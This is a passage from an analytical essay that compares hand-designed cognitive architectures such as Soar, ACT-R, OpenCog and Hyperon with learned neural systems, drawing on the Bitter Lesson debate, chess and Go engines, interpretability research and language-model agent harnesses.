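But investors gave much more to neural networks after AlexNet's success, so a project's funding depended partly on how well its method already seemed to work. The hardware explanation has the same problem, because companies now design chips specifically for neural networks. Benchmarks may also have favoured deep learning, since researchers can train a network directly on the kind of task a benchmark contains, while OpenCog's developers had to get several modules working first.

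To separate these causes, someone would have to give several teams with different designs the same money, suitable hardware and an agreed set of tests. Nobody has done this. Even Dileep George's well-funded programme at Astera may not separate them, because it will combine brain-inspired design with large-scale machine learning, and if it succeeds, it will be hard to tell which was responsible.

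## What comparisons of designed and learned systems show

On narrow tasks such as chess and image recognition, researchers have often compared hand-designed systems with systems that learned from data. These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the method than project histories do, but none of the tasks requires general intelligence.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a single conclusion from 70 years of AI research. His argument has three premises:

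1. The cost of computation falls exponentially. In slightly more time than a typical research project takes, researchers have far more of it.
2. Search and learning can make use of almost any amount of extra computation.
3. Building in human knowledge always helps at first, but the gains level off. The knowledge complicates the system, which makes extra computation harder to use, and researchers become attached to it.

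He concluded that methods based on search and learning outperform others in the long run, and that researchers should therefore build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself.

Most of his examples are contests. In 1997 a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

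These examples suit his conclusion well because each task had a clear measure of success, and researchers could collect or simulate plenty of data. IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue, is a mixed case because its programmers wrote much of its knowledge about good positions by hand.

Search does not always benefit from faster computers either, as the history of Cyc's theorem prover shows. The number of possibilities grows very quickly in both theorem proving and chess, but a chess program can stop after a few moves and score the position it has reached, while a half-finished proof is much harder to score.

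Sutton's advice would rule out much of what the dedicated AGI projects did. He wanted researchers to stop building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Monty has three-dimensional space built in, and Vicarious's schema networks have objects built in. But Sutton also praised modern vision networks that use convolution, which builds in a symmetry.

### Brooks's reply and Sutton's doubts

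The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, with the example of convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so they don't have to learn separately that a cat on the left and a cat on the right are both cats. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from data would increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude.

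Brooks argued that people had only moved their ingenuity into choosing the network's architecture and training regime, collecting the data and labeling the examples. He also thought networks lacked useful knowledge that people have, such as that stop signs are red. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a method, including electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

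Brooks is right about the human work, but some kinds of work produce much more than others. Cyc's staff had to keep writing rules for each new subject, whereas a system built on one architecture can learn millions of facts. Sutton still saw a role for human design, but he wanted people to design ways of learning instead of the knowledge itself.

OpenCog's community also discussed this dispute on the project's mailing list. In the post *A Better Lesson*, Rodriguez-Labra (2020) recalled that most people in an earlier thread had seemed to agree with Sutton. He recommended Brooks's reply and thought that using concepts people already have could be more useful than making a system learn everything from scratch.

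Sutton doubts that his essay is a reason to build larger language models, though many people cite it as one. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that these models use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and that they may run out of text to learn from. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake them, which would make language models another case where relying on human knowledge helps at first but is eventually surpassed by other methods.

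Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could always start from human knowledge, but that doing so had always turned out badly in practice. "Always" seems too strong, because the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol learned from human games before it improved by playing against itself. But its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games and beat that version 100–0, which supports Sutton's view of the longer run.

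Sutton may be right about language models, but they are still evidence against explicit design. Their knowledge comes from people, but no engineer decides which facts a model will contain or how it will represent them. Sutton also limited the scope of his lesson, calling it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

### Chess and Go

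DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself. Its designers gave it the rules, a convolutional network and Monte Carlo tree search, but no openings and no criteria for judging positions. Stockfish 8, the engine it was tested against, scored positions with a formula that programmers had built from ideas such as king safety and pawn structure.

In 2018 DeepMind reported 1,000 chess games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, in which each program had three hours plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, which gave it 57% of the points and a lead of about 50 points on the Elo rating scale. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero was evidently much better at choosing which positions to examine.

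The match doesn't show how much of this advantage came from learning, because the two programs also used different hardware and searched in different ways. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, and Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores.

Stockfish's developers made a cleaner comparison in 2020 by adding a small neural network to score positions while keeping their search. Yu Nasu had invented this type of network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The developers reported that the new version, Stockfish 12, played against Stockfish 11 and typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. In 2024 they removed the handwritten scoring formula completely.

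The old formula helped produce its replacement, because early networks trained on positions that Stockfish had already scored. Stockfish also kept its hand-designed search, which contains many rules for skipping unpromising moves. The developers normally accept a change only if it does well enough in thousands of test games. The dedicated AGI projects had no comparable way to test which of their ideas worked.

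DeepMind measured the value of search more directly with AlphaGo Zero. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, but the same network rated only 3,055 when it chose moves without searching ahead. At that gap, the version without search would almost never win a game against the full program.

### Convolution against more data

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested Brooks's example in 2020, the year after he gave it. They introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and has to learn how they relate to each other. They trained it on image collections of different sizes and compared it with convolutional networks on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

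| Images in the initial training | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million | Convolutional networks ahead |
| 14 million | Roughly level |
| 303 million | Vision transformer ahead, 88.6% to 87.5% |

In the last comparison, the transformer needed about a quarter as much computation for its initial training. Brooks therefore seems to have been wrong about the amount of computation needed, though learning the structure took a great deal of data. The transformer also still relies on some of its designers' assumptions, since it processes every square the same way at first.

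These results are consistent with Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps most at the start, but they give less support to his claim that it later gets in the way. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about as good as the published results for vision transformers with similar computing budgets. With enough data, convolution seems to neither help nor hurt much.

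Convolutional networks won with 1.3 million images for much the same reason that Monty and Vicarious's letter reader did well with few examples.

### Two olympiad systems

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six difficult problems, each worth seven points. DeepMind attempted them using formal languages in 2024 and ordinary language in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
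| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Input | Problems that people had translated into formal languages | The official problems in English |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Within the students' two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Medal standard | Silver, one point below gold | Gold, exactly at the threshold |

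The comparison is loose because the problems were different and DeepMind had another year to improve its models. AlphaProof also combined designed and learned parts, so the comparison isn't between a hand-designed reasoner and a learned one. The designed part was Lean, a formal language with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The learned part was a network that proposed the steps and was trained on the proofs that Lean accepted.

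AlphaProof faced the same explosion of possible steps that Cyc's theorem prover could not handle. It did much better largely because it had learned which steps were worth trying. OpenCog's developers had wanted attention allocation to guide PLN's choice of steps, but they designed the mechanism by hand.

The 2025 result shows that a model can write olympiad-level proofs without a formal language. But the proofs weren't automatically guaranteed to be correct, so people had to mark them. Sutton didn't think such successes showed that language models could learn about the physical world. He told Patel that mathematics is more like ordinary planning, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of its actions in the world from experience.

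### Structure that nobody specified

Trained networks can also develop some of the structure that AGI designers tried to build by hand. Kenneth Li and colleagues described an early example, Othello-GPT, in 2022. They trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board.

The researchers then trained separate classifiers, or probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for probes trained on a network with random weights. When the researchers changed the activity to flip a disc in the network's internal representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using this representation to predict moves,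 not just storing information that a probe could decode.

Such internal models can be unreliable. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and its performance fell sharply when they forced it to take detours.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues examined whether training had given Anthropic's Claude models a global workspace, the shared channel that LIDA's designers built by hand.

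They began with concepts that a model could put into words. At each layer, a language model has a long list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. The researchers calculated how a small change in h would affect the final layer at that position and later ones, then averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer, which they call the Jacobian lens:

J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

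readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for converting them into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout ranks the words that the model is disposed to use at some point, even if it never writes them. Each word corresponds to a direction in h that the researchers can strengthen, weaken or swap for another.

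In one test, researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

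A global workspace should make one piece of information available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the lens had shown little sign of the original concept, which was common with numbers.

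Other tasks seem to bypass the workspace. In one test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Spanish passage. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

They also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except for words that the model was about to write. The heaviest version of this reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but barely affected multiple-choice tests. Anthropic's summary was that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is slightly too strong, because the model's performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working.

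### How much like a workspace?

The lens can directly find only concepts whose names fit in one token, which is a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't interpret some of the readouts. They also can't tell whether the first third of the network lacks a workspace or the lens fails to detect one there. They don't claim to have found everything that global workspace theory describes. They didn't identify separate specialist modules, and a transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers.

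Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. The commentators in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) were interested but differed about what the work showed. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, called it a landmark because it gives researchers a mechanistic version of their theory to test. They noted that the structure had emerged without explicit training for it, and compared the finding with Adam Karvonen's discovery of an internal chessboard in a model trained only on written moves.

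Dehaene and Naccache also pointed out differences between the model and people. The workspace seems to hold about 25 active word directions, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But many of the 25 may belong to the same idea. When the researchers gave the model a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the readout at a time.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues didn't think the case for a global workspace was conclusive. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He was convinced that language models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but took no strong position on whether it resembles the workspace in global workspace theory. His replication makes it unlikely that the basic result is specific to Claude.

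People also designed part of this workspace. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the same list of numbers, much as OpenCog's programs all used one Atomspace. The designers provided this shared memory, and training determined what the layers store there and how they use it.

### What people still have to design

The comparisons support three claims to very different degrees: that learned knowledge beats handwritten knowledge, that learned modules beat hand-designed modules, and that intelligent systems need no design. People sometimes treat these as a single claim.

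Strong evidence shows that learned knowledge beats handwritten knowledge when a system has plenty of data or can practise against a clear score. Stockfish is the best example because its developers could replace the handwritten scoring formula with a learned one and keep the search. Handwritten knowledge is more useful when data is scarce, and it also works well when people know something exactly, such as the rules of chess. AlphaZero had those rules from the start, though DeepMind's later MuZero played about as well without using them to search ahead.

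Learned modules have largely replaced handwritten ones for recognising images and judging chess positions, but hand-designed search and proof checking remain useful. The workspace study suggests that training can produce some of the organisation that LIDA's designers specified. Nobody has compared the learned version with LIDA's on the same task, so it isn't known which is better.

People chose the architecture and the training task for every successful network described here, so none of these results suggests that intelligent systems need no design. Sutton accepts more of this than his essay might suggest. He told Patel that gradient descent doesn't itself make a network generalise well. When a network does, he said, "Humans did it", by trying different representations until they found a good one.

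Search and proof checking suit explicit design because their rules are exact and computers can apply them with little computation. A mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't need to trust the network that wrote a proof, provided the formal statement matches what she meant. Everyday knowledge is rarely so exact. A programmer can easily write down that a horse has one head, but would find it much harder to list everything that might make a horse refuse to enter a barn.

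OpenCog could divide the work as AlphaProof does, by training a network to choose premises for PLN, which would then calculate the conclusions. That might work better than another hand-designed attention mechanism, but it wouldn't make PLN as reliable as Lean, because PLN can follow its rules correctly and still be far off, as it was in the example of the pond full of penguins.

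## Language-model agents with memory and planning modules

Many programmers now build systems around a trained network and add memory and planning in the surrounding code. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result, and then chooses again. The code around the model, called the scaffold or harness, stores information between steps, selects the model's next input, and may prompt the model to plan before acting.

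A diagram of a language-model agent with memory and planning modules looks a lot like a diagram of Soar or LIDA. The resemblance means either that the earlier designers were right about how to organise a mind or that programmers have mostly reused their labels.

### Soar's cycle and the standard model

Soar keeps its current input, goals and intermediate results in working memory. Its skills are if-then rules in a separate procedural memory, and it has two further stores, for facts and for past events. Suppose a Soar robot has a dirty cup in front of it and a low battery:

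1. One rule proposes washing the cup, and another proposes recharging.
2. A third rule ranks recharging higher when the battery is low.
3. Soar selects recharging, and further rules carry it out.

If no rule can rank the two actions, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a subgoal to break the tie, for example by predicting the result of each action. It saves the answer as a new rule, a process its designers call chunking, so that it can choose immediately next time.

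In 2017, John Laird of Soar, Christian Lebiere of ACT-R and Paul Rosenbloom tried to write down what designers of cognitive architectures agreed on. They called the result the standard model of the mind, and later the Common Model of Cognition. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes its current form. Working memory is a hub for the other modules. Of the two long-term memories, one holds skills and can read and change all of working memory, while the other holds knowledge and can reach only a small section reserved for it there. Both store symbols with numbers attached. Sixteen assumptions describe how the parts work.

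Nobody can run the Common Model as a program. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) describes it as abstract and "radically incomplete" because it contains only what researchers agree a humanlike mind must have. According to USC ICT's *2017 Symposium*, a part is often missing because researchers have not yet agreed on it, not because it is unimportant.

Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, found that the two systems have similar structures even though ACT-R's designers mainly wanted to model people and Soar's mainly wanted to build general agents. This similarity has some value as evidence, but the designs aren't independent because the researchers had been reading each other's work for decades.

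### CoALA

In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Sumers, Yao and colleagues applied the older vocabulary to language-model agents. Their framework, CoALA, starts from an analogy with production systems, which are sets of if-then rules, like Soar's, for turning one state into another. A language model assigns a probability P(Y | X) to each possible continuation Y of a prompt X, then adds one continuation to the text. It therefore behaves like a production system that learned its rules from text and selects them probabilistically.

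Programmers can chain these steps, for example to have a model criticise its own work. Given a question Q, the model first adds an answer, giving Q A. It then adds a criticism, giving Q A C, and finally a better answer, giving Q A C A.

Sumers and colleagues also use the analogy to explain why researchers lost interest in systems like Soar. These systems needed many handwritten rules and worked only where people could describe the situation in logic. A language model works with any text and doesn't need handwritten rules, but the rules it learns are hard to read.

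The table sets the parts of a CoALA agent beside Soar's.

| Part | Soar | CoALA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Current input, goals and intermediate results | Variables that the code keeps between calls to the model |
| Episodic memory | Past behaviour | Records of earlier steps |
| Semantic memory | Facts about the world | Facts, usually as text |
| Procedural memory | If-then rules | The model's weights and the agent's code |
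| Choosing an action | Rules propose and rank actions | Code and model propose, evaluate and select actions |
| Learning a skill | Writes a new rule | Writes new code or retrains the model |

A CoALA agent could control the same robot without any rule about batteries, because the model has already learned in training that robots need power. The scaffold would retrieve relevant notes, prompt the model to propose and evaluate actions, carry out the best one, and record what happened.

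Unless the scaffold saves a model's conclusion, the model has to work it out again next time. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that CoALA prescribes no mechanism as definite as Soar's chunking. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory but criticizes it for lacking separate rules for updating facts and experiences. A research finding should stay in memory until better evidence replaces it, while the memory of a user's correction from yesterday should usually fade.

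CoALA is also very broad. Sumers and colleagues use it to describe five agents, three of which have no long-term memory. Only one of the five, Tree of Thoughts, goes through all three stages of proposing, evaluating and selecting. CoALA's shared vocabulary is useful for comparing agents, but because the framework fits nearly any agent, it can't explain why some of them work well.

### Retrieving a memory

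An agent that runs for days collects more records than its model can usefully read at once, so the scaffold has to choose among them. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Generative Agents* with 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. ChatGPT chose what the characters said and did, and the scaffold kept a list of everything each one observed. Park and colleagues credited Soar and ACT-R as predecessors but objected that agents built on such systems could act only through procedures that people had written.

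Their scaffold scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone out in the paper's examples. Relevance is how similar the memory is to the current situation, calculated from lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The scaffold rescales each score so that the lowest among the memories is 0 and the highest is 1, then adds the three together.

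ACT-R ranks memories by a quantity known as activation. Leaving out random noise, it is

activation = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …) + boost from the current context.

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each past use of the memory. John Anderson, who created ACT-R, wanted the formula to reflect how likely a person is to need a memory again. With Lael Schooler, he found a similar pattern in newspaper headlines, where the chance that a word reappears depends on how often and how recently it has appeared.

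Suppose an agent is deciding what to cook for Ben and has three memories, each used only once. The table gives invented values for importance, relevance and context, with rescaled values in brackets.

| Memory | Age | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Generative Agents score | ACT-R context boost | ACT-R activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I tidied the kitchen | 1 hour | 0.995 (1) | 2 (0) | 0.3 (0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
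| Ben brought some lemons | 24 hours | 0.887 (0.83) | 4 (0.33) | 0.6 (0.6) | 1.76 | 1.0 | −0.59 |
| Ben is allergic to nuts | 200 hours | 0.367 (0) | 8 (1) | 0.8 (1) | 2.00 | 1.5 | −1.15 |

With these numbers, the two methods give opposite rankings. Generative Agents ranks the allergy first, and ACT-R ranks it last. ACT-R would do slightly better in practice because its rules can request a memory about Ben. That request would exclude the kitchen memory, so ACT-R would retrieve the one about the lemons.

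ACT-R has no term for importance, so a memory becomes strong mainly through use. If the agent had also retrieved the allergy memory 150, 100 and 50 hours ago, that memory's activation would rise to 0.57, the highest of the three. Generative Agents takes into account when the scaffold last retrieved a memory, but not how often.

The Generative Agents ranking is clearly safer for a cook, but it works because the language model has already learned that allergies matter. Its formula is simple and relies on the model for the hardest judgement, which is how important each memory is. ACT-R's formula contains only counts, times and associations, which a psychologist can check against experiments on human memory.

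### The Smallville ablation

Park and colleagues stored two further kinds of memory, reflections and plans. Reflections were general conclusions that the scaffold had the model draw from recent events two or three times a day. When a character named Klaus was asked whom he would spend an hour with, he chose the neighbour he met most often, but once he had reflections he chose Maria, because they shared an interest in research. Without plans, Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

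To test these parts, the researchers interviewed the characters after two simulated days, asking questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" They had 100 people rank five sets of answers by believability, then converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players.

| Memories available | Score |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
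| Observations only | 25.64 |
| None of these | 21.21 |
| Human crowdworkers playing the character | 22.95 |

Park and colleagues report a gap of eight standard deviations between the full version and the version without memories. That exaggerates the difference, because TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a score and shrinks as more people vote. With TrueSkill's default settings, the scores imply that the full version would beat the version without memories about 93% of the time and the version without reflections about 69% of the time.

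Letting the model read plain observations of what had happened to its character added 4.43 points, more than reflections (3.01) or plans (1.24). The order in which components were removed may affect these figures, since the researchers never removed plans while keeping reflections.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether planning improves behaviour. All the versions answered questions about the same two days, when the full system was running. The researchers hid some of the stored text during the interviews but didn't rerun the town without a planner, because the simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. Klaus's three lunches are better evidence for planning, but they are only an anecdote.

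Even the full version made mistakes that people wouldn't. One character said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. The neighbour was a character in the simulation, and the language model had supplied the detail about the book. Twelve characters heard about a Valentine's Day party and five attended. Of the other seven, four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

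### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's much newer *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model's scores on the benchmark's unfamiliar games under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, the adapter replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

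The table gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons, and the gap between them in percentage points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the last row, where Astra in the adapter with no reasoning scored 34 points higher than Astra in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

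TNW's title goes too far. Its article gives a score of 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Standard harness. Astra's best score in that harness is about 55 points higher, a bigger gain than the 36 points the adapter added at maximum effort. But at medium effort and below, the adapter added about 60 points or more. Scores with the adapter were already near 100%, so it couldn't have added much more, and it isn't clear whether the newer model or the adapter matters more in general. Scores for Sol in both harnesses would show whether the adapter also helps a weaker model.

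The adapter mainly gives the model better access to its own earlier work. It contains nothing like Soar's rules for ranking actions or Smallville's reflections. Without that access, a model may have to rediscover what a button does because it did not record it the first time. This would also explain why the Standard runs cost roughly $26,000 to $50,000 each and the adapter runs $17,000 to $23,000. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

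ARC Prize introduced preserved reasoning and compaction at the same time, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. The model in the bottom row does no hidden reasoning and should have little of it to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score by 61.5 points. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping the conversation.

The result supports the very general claim that an agent needs to remember what it is doing, but not any particular division of memory into modules. Keeping the right information available is the purpose of working memory in cognitive architectures, and Soar's designers understood the need for it decades ago.

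Which harness is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize wants a common test for all companies' models and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity" in how few actions it needed. That comparison used the adapter, which seems reasonable because the human players also kept their thoughts between moves.

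### Does training take over from the scaffold?

Step-by-step reasoning soon moved from the scaffold into the model. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised a model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Two years later, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, so programmers who used it no longer needed the phrase.

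Coding agents went through a similar change. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues at Princeton built SWE-agent, which gave a language model special commands for viewing and editing files. With GPT-4 Turbo, it fixed 18% of the software problems in a test set, compared with 11% for an agent that had only an ordinary command line. In 2025 the team released a version of about 100 lines of code that used only the command line. With a newer model, it solved about 65% of the problems in a related set. The two sets differ, and newer models may have seen some of the problems in training, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the team concluded that better models had made much of the special interface unnecessary.

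Memory is harder to move into the model, because training can teach a model to take good notes but not what a user will say later. Either the scaffold has to store that information or the model has to keep learning while people use it. OpenAI has partly combined training and scaffold. In November 2025 it announced that it had trained its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue its work through compaction. The software still shortens the history, but the model has been trained to work with the shortened version.

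Park and colleagues expected memory, planning and reflection to remain the basic parts of agents as models improved. So far they seem right about memory, but models now do much of the planning and reflection without a separate procedure to trigger it.

### OmegaClaw: Hyperon's memory around a language model

Goertzel's team has built an agent, OmegaClaw, using parts of Hyperon. According to Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, the team made it by rewriting OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in MeTTa and connecting it to the Atomspace. It is the first product of the Hyperon project that ordinary people can easily talk to.

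The setup guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* describes an agent with working memory, long-term memory and the Atomspace. The agent can also call two logic engines, one using Hyperon's PLN and the other the logic of NARS. The two can give very different answers, which raises the question of which to trust.

According to the guide, the engines are "orchestrated by the LLM", so the language model decides when to use formal reasoning and what to do with the answer. This is nearly the reverse of Goertzel's stated plan for Hyperon, in which the main system consults a language model as one source of knowledge. The OmegaClaw project says its MeTTa core has only about 200 lines, which can still do something important but are far too few to contain much knowledge of the world. Goertzel acknowledges "rather light use" of symbolic reasoning so far.

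In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel says the symbolic part gives the agents more long-term memory, and more of a sense of self, than an ordinary coding agent has. This describes the design rather than a measured result. To test the claim, researchers could run the same language model on the same long tasks with the Atomspace, with a plain text file of notes, and with neither. They could then switch each logic engine on and off. If the text file did as well as the Atomspace, the benefit would come from having a memory at all, as it mostly seems to in Smallville and ARC-AGI-3.

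The logic engines have a better chance of adding something to the language model. OmegaClaw's developers say it can show an auditable trail of its reasoning, whereas a language model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer. But the language model still has to choose the premises and translate them correctly into formal logic.

Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, also argues that OmegaClaw can "possess" a goal rather than merely follow an instruction, meaning that if someone deletes the written goal, the system's other processes will restore it and act on it again. This definition is good because it is testable, but it may be too easy to satisfy. Goertzel explains that the goal pervades the agent's long-term memory. A language model reading that memory could probably infer the deleted goal from the remaining entries, so an ordinary agent that keeps detailed notes might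 pass the same test.

### A revival, or a likeness?

The case for a revival is strongest where people use old designs to build new agents. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that psychologists and AI researchers have already worked out which processes many tasks require and in what order. A programmer can assign each process to a language model. The old models usually covered only a narrow experiment, but a version that works in ordinary language can handle many more situations.

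The older designs may also show what current agents lack. In 2023 Sumers and colleagues wrote that agents rarely modified or deleted memories, and that they knew of no agent that learned better ways of retrieving them. Soar and ACT-R had mechanisms for forgetting long before then. If adding such a mechanism improved agents on new tasks, that would be good evidence that the earlier research is still useful.

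In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, Laird, Wray and colleagues go further, proposing to put a transformer inside Soar and train it continuously on the agent's experience. Soar would keep control, and the transformer would provide some of its memory and learning. This would be a much fuller revival than an agent that keeps notes in a file. It would also address a weakness of most language models, which stop learning from experience once their training ends. Laird and colleagues note that the proposal still has open challenges.

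Goertzel and Hyperon's other designers also went through the components of the standard model and explained how Hyperon would handle each one. Goertzel had earlier used the same list to assess the strengths and weaknesses of language models. Such a list can reveal a missing component, but having every component doesn't mean that they will work well together.

The resemblance between today's agents and the designs of the 2000s seems mostly superficial. The old designs specified how to choose actions and what form knowledge took, whereas a language model already contains knowledge and can often choose sensible actions with almost no scaffolding. A language model also fits the Common Model's description awkwardly, because most of its skills are in its weights, where there are no explicit symbols.

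Text has also made modules easier to integrate. Novamente's modules needed a specially designed format for sharing knowledge, but the memory, planner and tools in a language-model agent can exchange ordinary sentences. These sentences are less precise than logic, but the model can usually interpret them without a predefined format.

Because a language model can do something useful alone, developers can add one module, measure the difference and discard the module if it doesn't help. OpenCog's designers expected the main benefit only after many parts were working together, so they had much less to measure before then.

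Some of the explicit structure now comes from the model. During the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented a compact notation for positions, rules and plans. In another harness, which let it write and run code, it built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. An AGI designer in 2005 might have written similar small modules, but Astra could write them without anyone needing to know beforehand that the game would contain guards.
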